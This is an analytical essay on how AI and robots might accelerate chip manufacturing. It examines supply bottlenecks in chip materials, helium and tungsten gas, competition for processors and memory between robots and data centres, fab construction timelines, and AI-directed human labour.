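Ajinomoto's expansion plans look slow. It wants 50% more capacity by 2030, according to TechRadar's *Japanese firm behind ubiquitous MSG is ramping up production of key material*. It plans to start building its next plant in 2028 and open it in 2032. Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026) gives a forecast that the market for logic chips, which include processors, will grow by 37% in 2026 and 27% in 2027, or 74% over the two years, though some of that growth may come from higher prices.

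But Quartr also reports that Ajinomoto could raise output by moving from one shift to several. Three shifts might nearly triple it if the contractors that do much of the processing could keep up. Ajinomoto's chief executive said in June 2026 that the company could meet demand until 2030 and might open the new plant early, according to Digital Today. The 2032 date therefore reflects when Ajinomoto expects to need the plant, and the company could probably build one faster.

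The substrates are scarcer than the film. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, expects pressure on supply through 2028. Ibiden, a large producer, bought the site for its Ono plant in Japan in September 2021, started construction in December 2022 and finished in January 2025. It scheduled mass production to start in October 2025, four years after buying the land (Ibiden, 2025).

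In October 2026, Ibiden announced another ¥151 billion of investment. It includes capacity for Intel that will start production in 2029, according to *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029* (Chiang, 2026).

### Tungsten gas

Fabs use tungsten hexafluoride to deposit tungsten in the connections inside memory chips and processors. TrendForce (2026) puts output at 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. Two Japanese companies, Kanto Denka and Central Glass, make about a quarter of this, 2,000 to 2,200 tonnes. After China restricted tungsten exports, both companies warned Korean chipmakers that supplies might be disrupted, and reports said the two companies would stop production from July 2026.

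More than 80% of tungsten comes from China, according to TrendForce's *Peric Special Gases Drives China's Tungsten Gas Push Amid Memory Boom* (2026), so buying tungsten gas from another country doesn't necessarily avoid the restrictions. The South China Morning Post reported that by June 2026 the price of the gas had tripled in a year to more than 1,700 yuan ($251) per kilogram. At that price, a year's output would cost about $2.1 billion, up from $0.7 billion. Chipmakers can afford the difference, and Bazilian and colleagues found in July that the gas was still available.

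A lasting shortage of tungsten would be harder to fix, because new mines take five to seven years, according to Edison Group's *Tungsten*. Factories also need tungsten carbide for the cutting edges of machine tools, so a boom in robot production would compete with fabs for the metal. Seisanzai Japan's *A.L.M.T. Corp. to build new factory in Toyama* (2026) reports that one Japanese producer plans a plant that will raise its tungsten powder capacity by 50%, but the plant will still need raw tungsten to process.

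Better forecasting might not have prevented this squeeze. TECHCET's *Supply Tightening Expected for Specialty Electronic Gases* (August 2022) predicted that supplies of the gas could tighten by 2025 or 2026. TECHCET got the date right but expected the cause to be growing demand rather than export controls, which a demand forecast can't predict.

### Helium

Fabs use helium for cooling and finding leaks, and it has no good substitute. Companies extract it from natural gas. Qatar produced 63 million cubic metres in 2025, a third of the world's supply, according to *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026). At the end of February 2026, Iranian strikes hit Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex, and production stopped two days later. Tom's Hardware warned in *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* that fabs would feel the effects within weeks.

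Ten weeks into the helium crisis, Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production. GlobalFoundries expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin per quarter.

Stockpiles can only be part of the explanation, because helium leaks from storage containers at about 1% a day, according to IDTechEx, so a store loses a quarter of its gas in a month and 60% in three months. Recycling probably mattered more. TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses. A fab that recovers 85% needs only 15% as much new gas, so ignoring leaks, its stock lasts more than six times as long as it would without recycling.

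In a shortage, helium suppliers also give priority to critical industries such as chipmaking, according to Fortune (2026). This works because other users can get by with less. Priority would help chipmakers much less if chipmaking grew to use most of the world's helium.

Ten weeks is also a short test, since the Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* reports that the damaged production lines could take years to rebuild.

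### How the delays build up

Photoresist shows how long even a small expansion can take. Resist makers buy its main ingredient, a resin, from chemical companies. Harima Chemicals' *Start of Construction of New Resist Resin Plant and New Research Building* (2026) describes a 750-square-metre plant that will roughly double the company's resin capacity. Construction began in June 2026 and should end in June 2027. Pilot production is due to start the next month, and mass production in June 2028. Harima probably needs most of the year before mass production to adjust the process and get customers' approval.

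Suppose a chipmaker approves a fab in January 2027, and none of its suppliers has spare capacity. The fab is ready after 20 months, as in the fast Taiwanese case, but it needs a resist that depends on a new resin plant. The table uses Harima's times for construction and the start of mass production. The other times are invented.

| Step | Each company waits for an order | Suppliers expand in advance |
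|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker approves the fab | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Resist maker learns how much the fab needs | March 2028 | January 2027 |
| Resin maker approves a new plant | June 2028 | January 2027 |
| Its equipment arrives and construction starts | December 2028 | July 2027 |
| Resin plant is finished | December 2029 | July 2028 |
| Resin plant starts mass production | December 2030 | July 2029 |
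| Fab finishes qualifying the resist | June 2031 | July 2029 |
| **Delay after the fab is ready in September 2028** | **33 months** | **10 months** |

In the second column, the chipmaker shares its plans on the day it approves the fab, and the resin maker trusts them enough to start at once. The fab also qualifies resist made from pilot batches while the resin plant prepares for mass production. These changes save 23 months without anyone working faster. If the resin maker started ten months before the chipmaker approved the fab, there would be no delay.

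Faster building helps less. If robots halved both the wait for equipment and the construction time, the delay would fall by nine months, from 33 to 24 in the first column and from ten to one in the second.

This is close to a worst case. A new fab processes few wafers at first and can usually buy some resist from existing plants, so a shortage would slow it down rather than keep it shut.

A surge in growth also becomes larger for companies further up the supply chain. Suppose a resin maker expands by 10% a year and replaces 5% of its equipment, so it buys new equipment equal to 15% of what it has. To double its capacity in a year, it would have to buy 105%, or seven times as much. The company that makes its reactors would then have to increase output far more than the fab that started the surge.

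### What robots and AI could speed up

Robots could shorten plant construction, and AI could help with plant design, chemical analysis and forecasting. Many of the plants should need few workers, because liquids and gases flow through pipes and the same process runs repeatedly. Harima's new plant will have automated controls, and in 2025 Ajinomoto opened a plant with automated systems. People still have to change filters, repair pumps and clean equipment, jobs much like maintenance in a fab. Even so, chemical plants will probably be easier to automate than scanner factories.

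Qualification would still take time. After the three to four months that a leading-edge wafer spends in the fab, engineers have to find out how long the chips last. They speed up ageing with heat, by a factor of

exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

Here *T*₁ is the normal temperature and *T*₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin. *E* measures how strongly heat speeds up the failure, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. For a typical *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, chips age 78 times faster at 125°C than at 55°C. A six-week test of 1,000 hours at 125°C therefore ages chips as much as almost nine years of use at 55°C.

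Raising the test temperature to 150°C would cut the test from six weeks to less than two. But a film or adhesive might then fail in a way it never would in normal use, so engineers can't keep shortening the test by adding heat.

One round of wafers and ageing tests therefore takes about five months. If engineers need three rounds, each based on the results of the last, the work takes 15 months, close to the 18 to 24 months for tungsten gas. Three rounds is a guess, and engineers can answer some questions with simpler tests that don't need finished chips.

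AI could help by reducing the number of rounds or getting wafers through the fab faster. If each wafer takes 30 days, as Binder assumes, three rounds take seven or eight months. Chemical reactions in the supplier's plant also take time, though a company can often make up for slow reactions by installing more reactors.

Mines are the slowest suppliers to expand. Robots could speed up digging, but governments control permits and exports. They could issue permits much sooner if they considered it urgent, and the largest increase in supply might come from a political agreement rather than a new mine.

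### Substitutes and early payment

Chipmakers can sometimes switch materials, as some memory makers have started to do by replacing tungsten with molybdenum. Switching takes longer when the new material has to match one that engineers have improved for decades. Ajinomoto reportedly cut supplies of its ABF chip packaging film to China by 30% in 2026, and Chinese companies are rushing to qualify their own, but China makes less than 5% of the film it needs (James, 2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*).

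Paying suppliers to expand early looks more promising, because their plants are cheap. Nittobo has committed ¥80 billion to expansion, and Ibiden's latest investment is ¥151 billion. Fuso Chemical, which makes silica for polishing wafers, is spending ¥40 billion on a plant due to open in February 2029, according to Japan IR. Together these cost about $1.7 billion, less than a tenth of the price of one large fab. If a chipmaker or AI company paid for such plants and half of them stood idle, it would lose less than $1 billion. A company building several fabs could absorb that loss far more easily than a supplier like Nittobo could.

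Nvidia, AMD and large cloud companies have reserved substrate capacity through 2028 and are pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030, according to *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026). The co-investment deals that Wang describes can pay for new plants, while reservations alone add no capacity.

If buyers waited until AI and robots had caused a surge in demand, material shortages could hold back new fabs for two or three years. If they paid for spare plants beforehand, the delay could be much shorter, except where a material depends on new mines. Suppliers would still have to expand for each later doubling of demand, and their customers would have to commit to each expansion about two years ahead.

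## Whether robots and AI data centres compete for the same chips

Robots and AI data centres would compete mainly over the robot's main processor and memory, which need the same kinds of fab as a data centre's chips. AI companies already want more accelerators than they can buy, and an autonomous sector would need chips for its robots too. Even when a fab has its scanners and materials, its owner still has to choose whose chips to make.

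### The chips inside a robot

| Chip | What it does | Process | Do accelerators use the same capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Interprets camera images and plans movements | Leading-edge or slightly older | Yes |
| Working memory (DRAM) | Holds the AI model and recent data | Specialised memory fabs | Yes |
| Storage (flash) | Keeps software and recordings when the power is off | Specialised memory fabs | Partly, because data centres also buy flash |
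| Motor controllers | Time the current to each motor | Older | No |
| Power chips | Switch the current on and off | Older, sometimes on materials other than silicon | Very little, though data centres buy some |
| Sensors | Detect images, joint angles, force and balance | Older and specialised | No |

Most of these chips are in the joints. A typical robot motor has three sets of coils, six power transistors that switch current between them, and a controller. If all 78 of Optimus's joints worked this way, ten million robots would need 780 million controllers and 4.7 billion transistors. Chipmakers already ship tens of billions of simple controllers a year. TrendForce's *Development of China's Humanoid Robot Industry* (2026) forecasts that Chinese robot makers will use electric-car suppliers for motion and power parts, although robots need smaller parts than cars do.

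A shortage of even cheap chips can stop production. In 2021, cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips costing a few dollars, and the shortage cost the industry an estimated $210 billion, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the American think tank CNAS. A sudden surge in robot production could cause a similar shortage, but robot makers would be competing with carmakers rather than data centres.

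### How scarce processors and memory are

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. In May 2026, CNAS reported that the company's 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest accelerators, had run near or above full capacity since late 2025, partly because TSMC was postponing maintenance. Customers had booked its next process, 2-nanometre, through 2028. Advanced packaging, which joins an accelerator's processor to its memory, was less of a problem than in 2023.

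AI companies used to get more chips by outbidding phone makers for production slots, but TSMC's total capacity now limits them. Robot makers could try to outbid AI companies. However, TSMC reserves some capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when others would pay more, and most robot makers have no such record.

Memory is at least as scarce. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked DRAM chips that take three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so each extra gigabyte of HBM leaves several fewer gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for other buyers. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025.

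The shortage has continued. In October 2026, SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, reported record sales and an operating margin of about 80%. It warned that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

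Reports differ on how much of SK Hynix's future memory output is still available to buy. *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) describes the company as sold out through 2029. Ganglani reports that long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Both could be true if customers have reserved the rest less formally. SK Hynix's shares had lost half their value since the middle of the year, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If it did, robot makers would find memory much easier to buy.

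### Are robot makers short of chips?

More than a dozen large companies, including Tesla, signalled in early 2026 that the DRAM shortage would constrain production (Mochizuki 2026, *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis*). In June, American trade associations for carmakers, medical device makers and others asked the government to act (CSIS, *AI Has a Memory Problem*).

This is weak evidence about robots, because Tesla mostly makes cars, and it has blamed Optimus' delays on hands, durability and AI. Nobody seems to have reported a humanoid production line stopping for lack of chips. The whole industry makes about 54,000 humanoids a year, which takes so few chips that a shortage would probably raise its costs before it stopped production.

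Tesla is nonetheless planning for much larger numbers. In July 2026, Elon Musk confirmed that Tesla had ordered equipment for Terafab, a chip development facility in Austin (Chen (2026), *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab*). The wider project would supply Tesla and Musk's other companies, SpaceX and xAI, so robots and AI data centres would share its output (Yu (2026), *Inside Terafab*). *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex (2026)) gives a target of 2027 for test chips and a possible expansion costing $119 billion.

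The first investment in Terafab is $16.8 billion, for a site with a planned 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. That is less than the price of one large fab, and even $119 billion would pay for only about six. Owning a fab would protect Tesla from being outbid for production slots, but Tesla would still have to wait in line for scanners.

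### Computing for ten million robots

Binder's figures are 10^15 operations per second (1 PFLOP/s) for each human-equivalent mind and about 30 PFLOP/s for each eight-accelerator server. At those rates, ten million robots running at once, each with one such mind, would need about 330,000 servers, or 2.7 million accelerators.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* provides a common unit for comparing this with production. It converts every accelerator into a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used model from 2022, based on how many 8-bit operations it can do per second. An H100 does about 2 PFLOP/s, roughly half of what Binder assumes per accelerator. Binder probably used the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations that can skip zeros. At the lower speed, ten million robots would need the equivalent of 5 million H100s.

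The world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Sales in 2025 were therefore about 13 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year, so sales in 2026 should be about 33 million. Ten million robots would need 15% of those 2026 sales.

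The estimate for the human mind could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, which makes an enormous difference.

| Computing per robot | H100s for ten million robots | Time to make them at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 50,000 | 13 hours |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 5 million | 8 weeks |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 500 million | 15 years |

Even a much smaller error would matter. If each robot needed 6.6 PFLOP/s, ten million of them would use all the accelerators made in 2026.

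In the worst case, though, robots would be too expensive to use long before they took up the world's supply of chips. At Binder's price of $425,000 per server and the lower speed, 1 PFLOP/s costs about $27,000, almost as much as his $30,000 robot body. A robot that needed 100 PFLOP/s would require $2.7 million of computing hardware. If it replaced four manual workers earning $40,000 each, it would take 17 years to save that much in wages.

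Better software could quickly reduce the computing each robot needs. The number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year for the past five years, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If robot software improved as fast, the computing needed per robot would fall by a factor of nine in two years. But developers might use some of the gain to run larger models that make fewer mistakes.

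On the central estimate, accelerators are unlikely to limit robot numbers significantly before 2030. The humanoids made in 2026 would need about seven hours' worth of accelerator production. Making ten million robots a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for the end of 2030, would require 15% of 2026's accelerator output each year.

### On board or in a data centre

These figures are for robots whose computing is done in data centres, but some of it has to happen on board. A robot may adjust its motors 1,000 times a second, which leaves a millisecond for each adjustment. A signal through optical fibre takes that long just to reach a data centre 100 kilometres away and return, and wireless links and network queues add more. A robot can wait for a data centre to choose which pipe to fit next, but it probably has to compute on board how to catch a pipe that has started to slip.

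Power consumption is the main reason not to put all of a robot's computing on board. An accelerator draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so it would drain a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in two hours even if the robot stood still. A robot arm beside an etch tool could use mains power, but a walking robot needs a processor that draws less power.

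Data centres also use their chips more fully. If a robot works 4,000 hours a year, its onboard processor is idle more than half the time, whereas a data centre can switch an accelerator to another robot or job.

Onboard computing would at least avoid the need for HBM and its advanced packaging. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026) describes HBM as unsuitable for onboard use and lists LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM, as one of the leading alternatives. But the big memory makers that produce HBM also make LPDDR5X, so switching to it reduces competition with data centres less than it seems to.

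Suppose a robot carries 128 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. If its AI ran in a data centre instead, it would need about half of an H100's computing power and memory, including 40 gigabytes of HBM. Making that much HBM takes as many wafers as making 120 to 160 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The robot therefore uses about the same amount of memory manufacturing capacity either way.

Ten million robots with 128 gigabytes of memory each would need as much as 160 million phones with 8 gigabytes each. Phone makers sell about 1.2 billion phones a year, and CNAS cites forecasts that the memory shortage will shrink their market by 13% in 2026. If that means 13% fewer phones sold, the drop is also about 160 million phones. Equipping ten million robots would therefore be possible, but it could squeeze other buyers about as much as the AI boom has squeezed phone makers this year.

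### Building a fab takes few chips

A large fab takes up to 5,000 robot-years to build if robots are as productive as people. Running 5,000 robots at 1 PFLOP/s each would take 2,500 H100s, or about 1,300 of the faster accelerators Binder assumes.

Suppose the new fab processes 20,000 wafers a month. An H100's processor covers about eight square centimetres, so roughly 60 fit on a wafer. If half of them work, the fab makes 600,000 working processors a month and can replace the robots' 2,500 in three hours.

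| Construction robots | At 1 PFLOP/s each | At 100 PFLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, as productive as people | 3 hours of the fab's output | 13 days |
| 50,000, a tenth as productive | 30 hours | 4 months |

The wafer numbers are assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the result. A more important limitation is that this fab makes only processors. The HBM comes from memory fabs, and the finished accelerators also need packaging, so more processors help only if memory and packaging output also grows.

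A fab quickly makes up for the chips used in the robots that build it, because the robots work on each fab for about a year, while the fab makes chips for many years. If the chip industry doubled its number of fabs every year, it would need more construction robots each year, but they would still use a tiny part of its output.

Robots in the rest of the economy could use far more chips. Farms, warehouses and kitchens would need robots permanently, and there are many more such workplaces than fabs. A billion robots, each doing the work of four people, could do more work than the world's workforce does now. At 1 PFLOP/s each, they would need 500 million H100s, which would take 15 years to make at the 2026 rate. If accelerators lasted five years, 14 fabs like the one above would have to work full-time just to replace them.

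If accelerator sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would reach about 500 million H100s a year in 2029. But some of the recent growth came from taking capacity that phone makers used to buy, which can't continue indefinitely. If wafer output instead grew by 24% a year, in line with the planned growth in scanners, and computing power per wafer grew by 30% a year, output in 2029 would be only about 140 million H100s. Robots and data centres could therefore compete seriously once there were hundreds of millions of robots, or much sooner if each robot needed more computing power than Binder assumes.

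### How owners would divide scarce chips

A few companies would decide how most AI accelerators are used. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An owner trying to earn as much as possible would move accelerators between uses until the last one added to each use earned the same amount.

The warehouse robot from earlier saves $20 an hour in wages. A $30,000 body that lasts 24,000 hours costs $1.25 an hour, which leaves $18.75 an hour for computing. If the robot uses half an H100, its owner can pay up to $37.50 an hour per H100, ignoring power and repairs.

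80,000 Hours estimates that running an accelerator costs about $2 an hour, and suggests that one doing a knowledge worker's job could earn $20 or even $200 an hour. The warehouse could therefore outbid many of today's users, but not those running the most valuable AI workers. If the robot needed more than about nine H100s, it wouldn't save enough to cover even $2 an hour for each chip.

The share of chips used in robots would probably grow over time. As 80,000 Hours argues, AI without robots would eventually run out of useful thinking to do, and an extra chip would then earn less than it cost to make. Robots could put the AI's plans and designs into practice, which would also make further thinking more valuable.

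AI companies might keep chips for research even when robots would earn more, because they could lose their whole business if they fell behind a rival. But at first, the chips for robots wouldn't have to come from research. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to other uses, such as choosing which posts and adverts people see. This reserve may not last, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power faster than the rest of the industry.

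An owner who wants the most chips in the long run has to compare future returns instead of today's earnings. Suppose its computing power could otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of accelerator sales. Over two years, 2,500 H100s would grow to about 15,600, which the fab in the example makes in 19 hours. So 2,500 H100s' worth of construction robots are a better investment if they can open the fab one day sooner and the owner gets the extra chips.

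That holds only if a labour shortage is delaying the fab. If human crews would have finished on time, or if the scanners arrive a year after the building is finished, using robots yields no extra chips. The same 2,500 H100s might be more useful running robots in a factory that makes scanner parts.

Research can also have a higher return, because better software works on chips that already exist. The world will have bought the equivalent of about 53 million H100s by the end of 2026. Getting 1% more useful work out of all of them would be like adding 530,000 H100s, almost a month of the fab's output, without waiting for construction. As long as such improvements are easy to find, AI companies have good reason to put most of their chips into research. The case for robots is stronger when those improvements become harder to find, or when a lack of workers is holding up a fab or one of its suppliers.

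## How the delays add up, and what people directed by AI can do meanwhile

Robot makers, toolmakers, fab builders and materials suppliers all need time to expand, but much of that time overlaps. How long growth stays tied to human-operated capacity depends on which of them have to wait for the others, and on how we define "tied".

### Three ways to depend on human-operated plants

If every human-operated plant closed overnight, an autonomous sector that still needed its first machines would never get started. A sector that had some machines but bought most of its new ones would keep growing, but at less than half its previous pace. A sector that made nearly everything but lacked one essential input would carry on until its stock of that input ran out or wore out, and then it would shrink.

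These forms of dependence end at very different times.

| What human-operated plants still supply | When this ends |
|---|---|
| The first machines | Once the sector has a working set, perhaps within a year |
| Most new machines | After 1.2 years in Binder's simple model at his main growth rate, or about 3.4 years if all new capital takes two years to come into use |
| An input that the sector can't make or do without | When robots can make the last such input. If engineers start automating mirror production in year three and need five years, this is year eight |

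The 1.2-year figure is based on Binder's main estimate of 0.59 a year, which already includes short delays. The 3.4-year figure replaces those delays with a two-year wait, so it uses the rate from the same estimate before he adds any delays. That rate is 0.70 a year, with plants running at emergency levels and costlier mining and fuel. After the wait, the sector's own output takes another 1.4 years (1/0.70) to catch up with the seed investment. The dates for mirrors are invented.

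Forecasts about different rows of this table can seem to conflict. Binder writes that the autonomous sector needs no labour or inputs from the rest of the economy, which is true only after the period in the last row has ended. A forecast that chipmaking will depend on ASML's staff for another decade could also be right, even if robots are making most other machines by then.

### From the decision to build to working chips

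Suppose AI becomes able to run capable robots, and a company wants more chips than existing fabs can make. For illustration, assume a robot factory takes nine months to build, chipmaking tools take 18, a fab takes 24, and reaching full output takes another six.

| How the company arranges the work | Months to full production |
|---|---|
| Build the robot factory, then the tools, then the fab | 9 + 18 + 24 + 6 = 57 |
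| Build the robot factory, then the tools and fab at the same time | 9 + 24 + 6 = 39 |
| People start the tools and fab at once | 24 + 6 = 30 |

The company would need the slowest arrangement only if robots had to do all the work and there were too few of them to do two jobs at once. In the fastest arrangement, the robot factory and the tools add no time to the total because both are ready before the fab.

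Some of these times may be too short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five years as the typical time to build a fab, which would raise the shortest total from 30 months to between 42 and 66. Six months to reach full output is reasonable for a copy of a working fab. But *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, written by a Samsung engineer, reports that leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years of test runs to get enough working chips from each wafer. If such a fab took 24 months to build, the total would be 36 to 48 months.

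On the other hand, Binder points out in *The AI industrial explosion part 2* that the economy will probably already have shifted a good deal towards automation and capital goods by the time AI can do everything. Fabs already under construction would open sooner, so the 30 months applies only to extra ones. The company can also start a new group of fabs every year instead of waiting 30 months between groups.

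### Why people would probably build the first wave

There is little reason to wait for robots, because people can start at once and hand over the remaining work if robots arrive in month nine. At $50 an hour, the 30 to 40 million hours of work on a large fab cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion. A $20 billion fab has to earn about $3 billion every nine months just to cover its depreciation. A company that waited nine months for robots could therefore lose more than it saved on labour, even if the robots worked for free.

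Denain and Rivière also expect robots to speed up factory construction only after companies have deployed large numbers of them.

Robots that joined the first wave halfway through might not save much time. The Samsung engineer says assembling an EUV scanner takes four to five months, or seven to nine including setup in the fab, so setup takes about three or four months. Scanners that arrive in month 18 would be ready around month 21 or 22. However quickly robots finished the building, the fab could open at most two or three months earlier.

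Robots would matter more in later waves and might well shorten them, but the table assumes that each wave takes as long as the first.

| Wave starts | Who builds the fabs | Who makes the tools | Full production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | People | People | Month 30 |
| Month 12 | People and robots | People | Month 42 |
| Month 36 | Mostly robots | People and robots, using designs that suit robots | Month 66 |

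There should be enough robots to build the fabs by the last of these waves. In Binder's 71-industry model, with plants running around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. Building 180 large fabs a year would take fewer than 10 million robots, even if each were only a tenth as productive as a person.

Different lags could reverse this order. Robots that start nine months after people will finish first only if they build a fab more than nine months faster, which is easier where people take a long time to build one.

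| Time people take | Robots must take less than | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 11 months | 1.8 times |
| 24 months | 15 months | 1.6 times |
| 36 months | 27 months | 1.3 times |
| 60 months | 51 months | 1.2 times |

The table assumes that the tools arrive in time. It also makes robots look better than it should in the lower rows, because some of the longer projects are slow to get permits, which robots can't speed up. If enough suitable robots already existed, the nine-month wait for them would disappear, and they would only have to work faster than people to finish sooner. They probably wouldn't be faster on their first fab.

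The most likely reason for robots to build the first wave of fabs is a long wait for tools, which people would still be making. If the tools took 33 months to arrive, robots could start in month nine, work no faster than people, and finish just in time for the tools. A wait that long is plausible, given how far ahead chipmakers are trying to order EUV scanners.

### Working on instructions from AI

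People could also get more done before the robots arrive through AI-directed human labour, in which an AI gives workers step-by-step instructions for physical tasks. A worker might wear a camera and microphone so that the AI can watch the job, explain the next step and point out mistakes. The AI could also coordinate thousands of workers and change the plan as soon as one fell behind.

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before factories are fully automated, because this requires only better AI and the workers already exist. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, with Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill, predicts the same order. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human work could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

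| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People who lose desk jobs to AI take up physical work |

The three gains multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to 10.

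Some of this is double counting, because the best firms are more productive partly thanks to better workers and better machines. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that AI without advanced robots would be slow to improve a firm's equipment.

The larger problem is that quadrupling effective labour doesn't quadruple output if the machines stay the same. In a standard economic formula, when the amount of machinery is fixed, output is proportional to *L*^*α*, where *L* is labour and *α* is labour's share of costs. With *α* at 0.6, quadrupling labour raises output 2.3-fold. Including the full threefold gain from better management brings the increase to about sevenfold. If labour is a quarter of costs, as it might be in a fab, quadrupling it raises output by only 41%.

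In Binder's model, electricity output takes 7.2 years to grow eightfold, even with unlimited free labour from the first day. People directed by AI can't do better than that, so a faster tenfold increase would have to come from getting much more out of existing machines. Some of that is possible, for example by running plants around the clock.

Davidson and Hadshar also mention solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as goods whose numbers doubled about every two years. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes six to seven years.

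The estimate could also be too low. A comment on the note relays David Manheim's objection that the best workers may be many times better than average, whereas the note assumes a bell curve with few extremes. The objection seems right for programmers and managers, but AI would be doing those jobs itself. Factory workers probably differ less, because machines set the pace of much of their work and even the best worker can't clean an etch chamber ten times as fast as a competent one.

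An increase of two to four times over several years seems more likely, mostly in industries whose plants now stand idle at night. This is a guess, and chipmaking would probably gain less than most industries.

### What AI could do for technicians, builders and toolmakers

A fab has little idle capacity for better workers to use. Suppose 70% of its chips work and its scanners run 80% of the time. Even if every chip worked and the scanners never stopped, output would rise only 1.8-fold.

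AI direction would help fabs more by making technicians easier to find. The Samsung engineer cites a McKinsey estimate of a shortage of 90,000 skilled technicians. A beginner could start useful work sooner if an AI recognised each part, listed the steps in order and checked the result on camera. Jobs that depend on touch would still take practice.

The engineer thinks better scheduling and logistics could take three to six months off a construction project that now lasts 18 to 38 months. The saving is limited because concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and crews can't install tools until the structure is complete. In the 30-month timeline, the tools' delivery date limits the saving to about three months anyway, so AI planning alone could achieve most of what robots could in the first wave.

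Doubling builders' productivity would increase the number of fabs built more than it would speed up the construction of each one. Building 180 large fabs a year, ten times the 2025 pace, would take 2.7 to 3.6 million full-time workers, or perhaps half as many with AI directing the work. That is a small fraction of the people who already work in construction, so chipmakers could build several waves of fabs before they had to rely on robots.

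Toolmakers might benefit most, since so much of their staff's knowledge is tacit. If experienced fitters wore cameras while aligning a scanner, an AI could learn what they look for and coach newcomers through the same job, which would make it easier to add shifts. This training would work best for tasks that come up on every scanner, because rare jobs, such as calibrating a new mirror-measuring machine, might provide only a few recordings a year.

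Developers could use the same recordings to train robots to replace the workers, who may resent both this and the constant monitoring. Davidson and Hadshar themselves warn that raising productivity this way might reduce people's freedom. Companies that guard their methods closely may also not want cameras on every workbench.

### A forecast of 20% to 30% faster growth

The Samsung engineer's forecast is far below tenfold. Even with capable humanoid robots, the engineer expects chip output to grow only 20% to 30% faster than usual over the next two to three years. Growth would rise from 14% a year to at most 18.2% for leading-edge chips, and from 7% a year to between 8.4% and 9.1% for all chips.

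After three years at the top rate, leading-edge output would be 11% higher than it would have been without the AI.

The engineer starts from an industry projection, lists the parts of chipmaking that AI could and couldn't speed up, and judges the overall effect. The engineer calls the 20% to 30% figure a guess, and no calculation connects it to the lists. After more than three years of building AI for fabs, the engineer is 70% to 80% confident about where the bottlenecks are, but much less confident about the effect on production.

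The forecast has some weaknesses. It applies the same percentage increase to all chips and to leading-edge chips, although EUV scanners limit only the leading-edge ones. It gives ASML's output as about 65 scanners a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another; the yearly figure is correct. It also covers mainly what humanoids could do inside a working fab, with little about robots that build fabs or make tools.

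The timeline still supports the engineer's caution. If a new fab takes 30 months to reach full production, fabs ordered after the AI arrives can contribute very little within two to three years. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML make more than 200 scanners a year within two years, but ASML currently plans to make only about half that many in 2028.

The forecast is a weaker guide to the number of AI chips, which can grow much faster than total output. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. With enough packaging and memory, existing logic fabs could have made four times as many AI processors by raising that 12% share to 48%. Phone makers and other customers would have had to give up some of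 their share, which has become harder since TSMC's newest lines filled up.

A single AI company can also grow faster than the industry by buying a larger share of the chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that one company might own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time.

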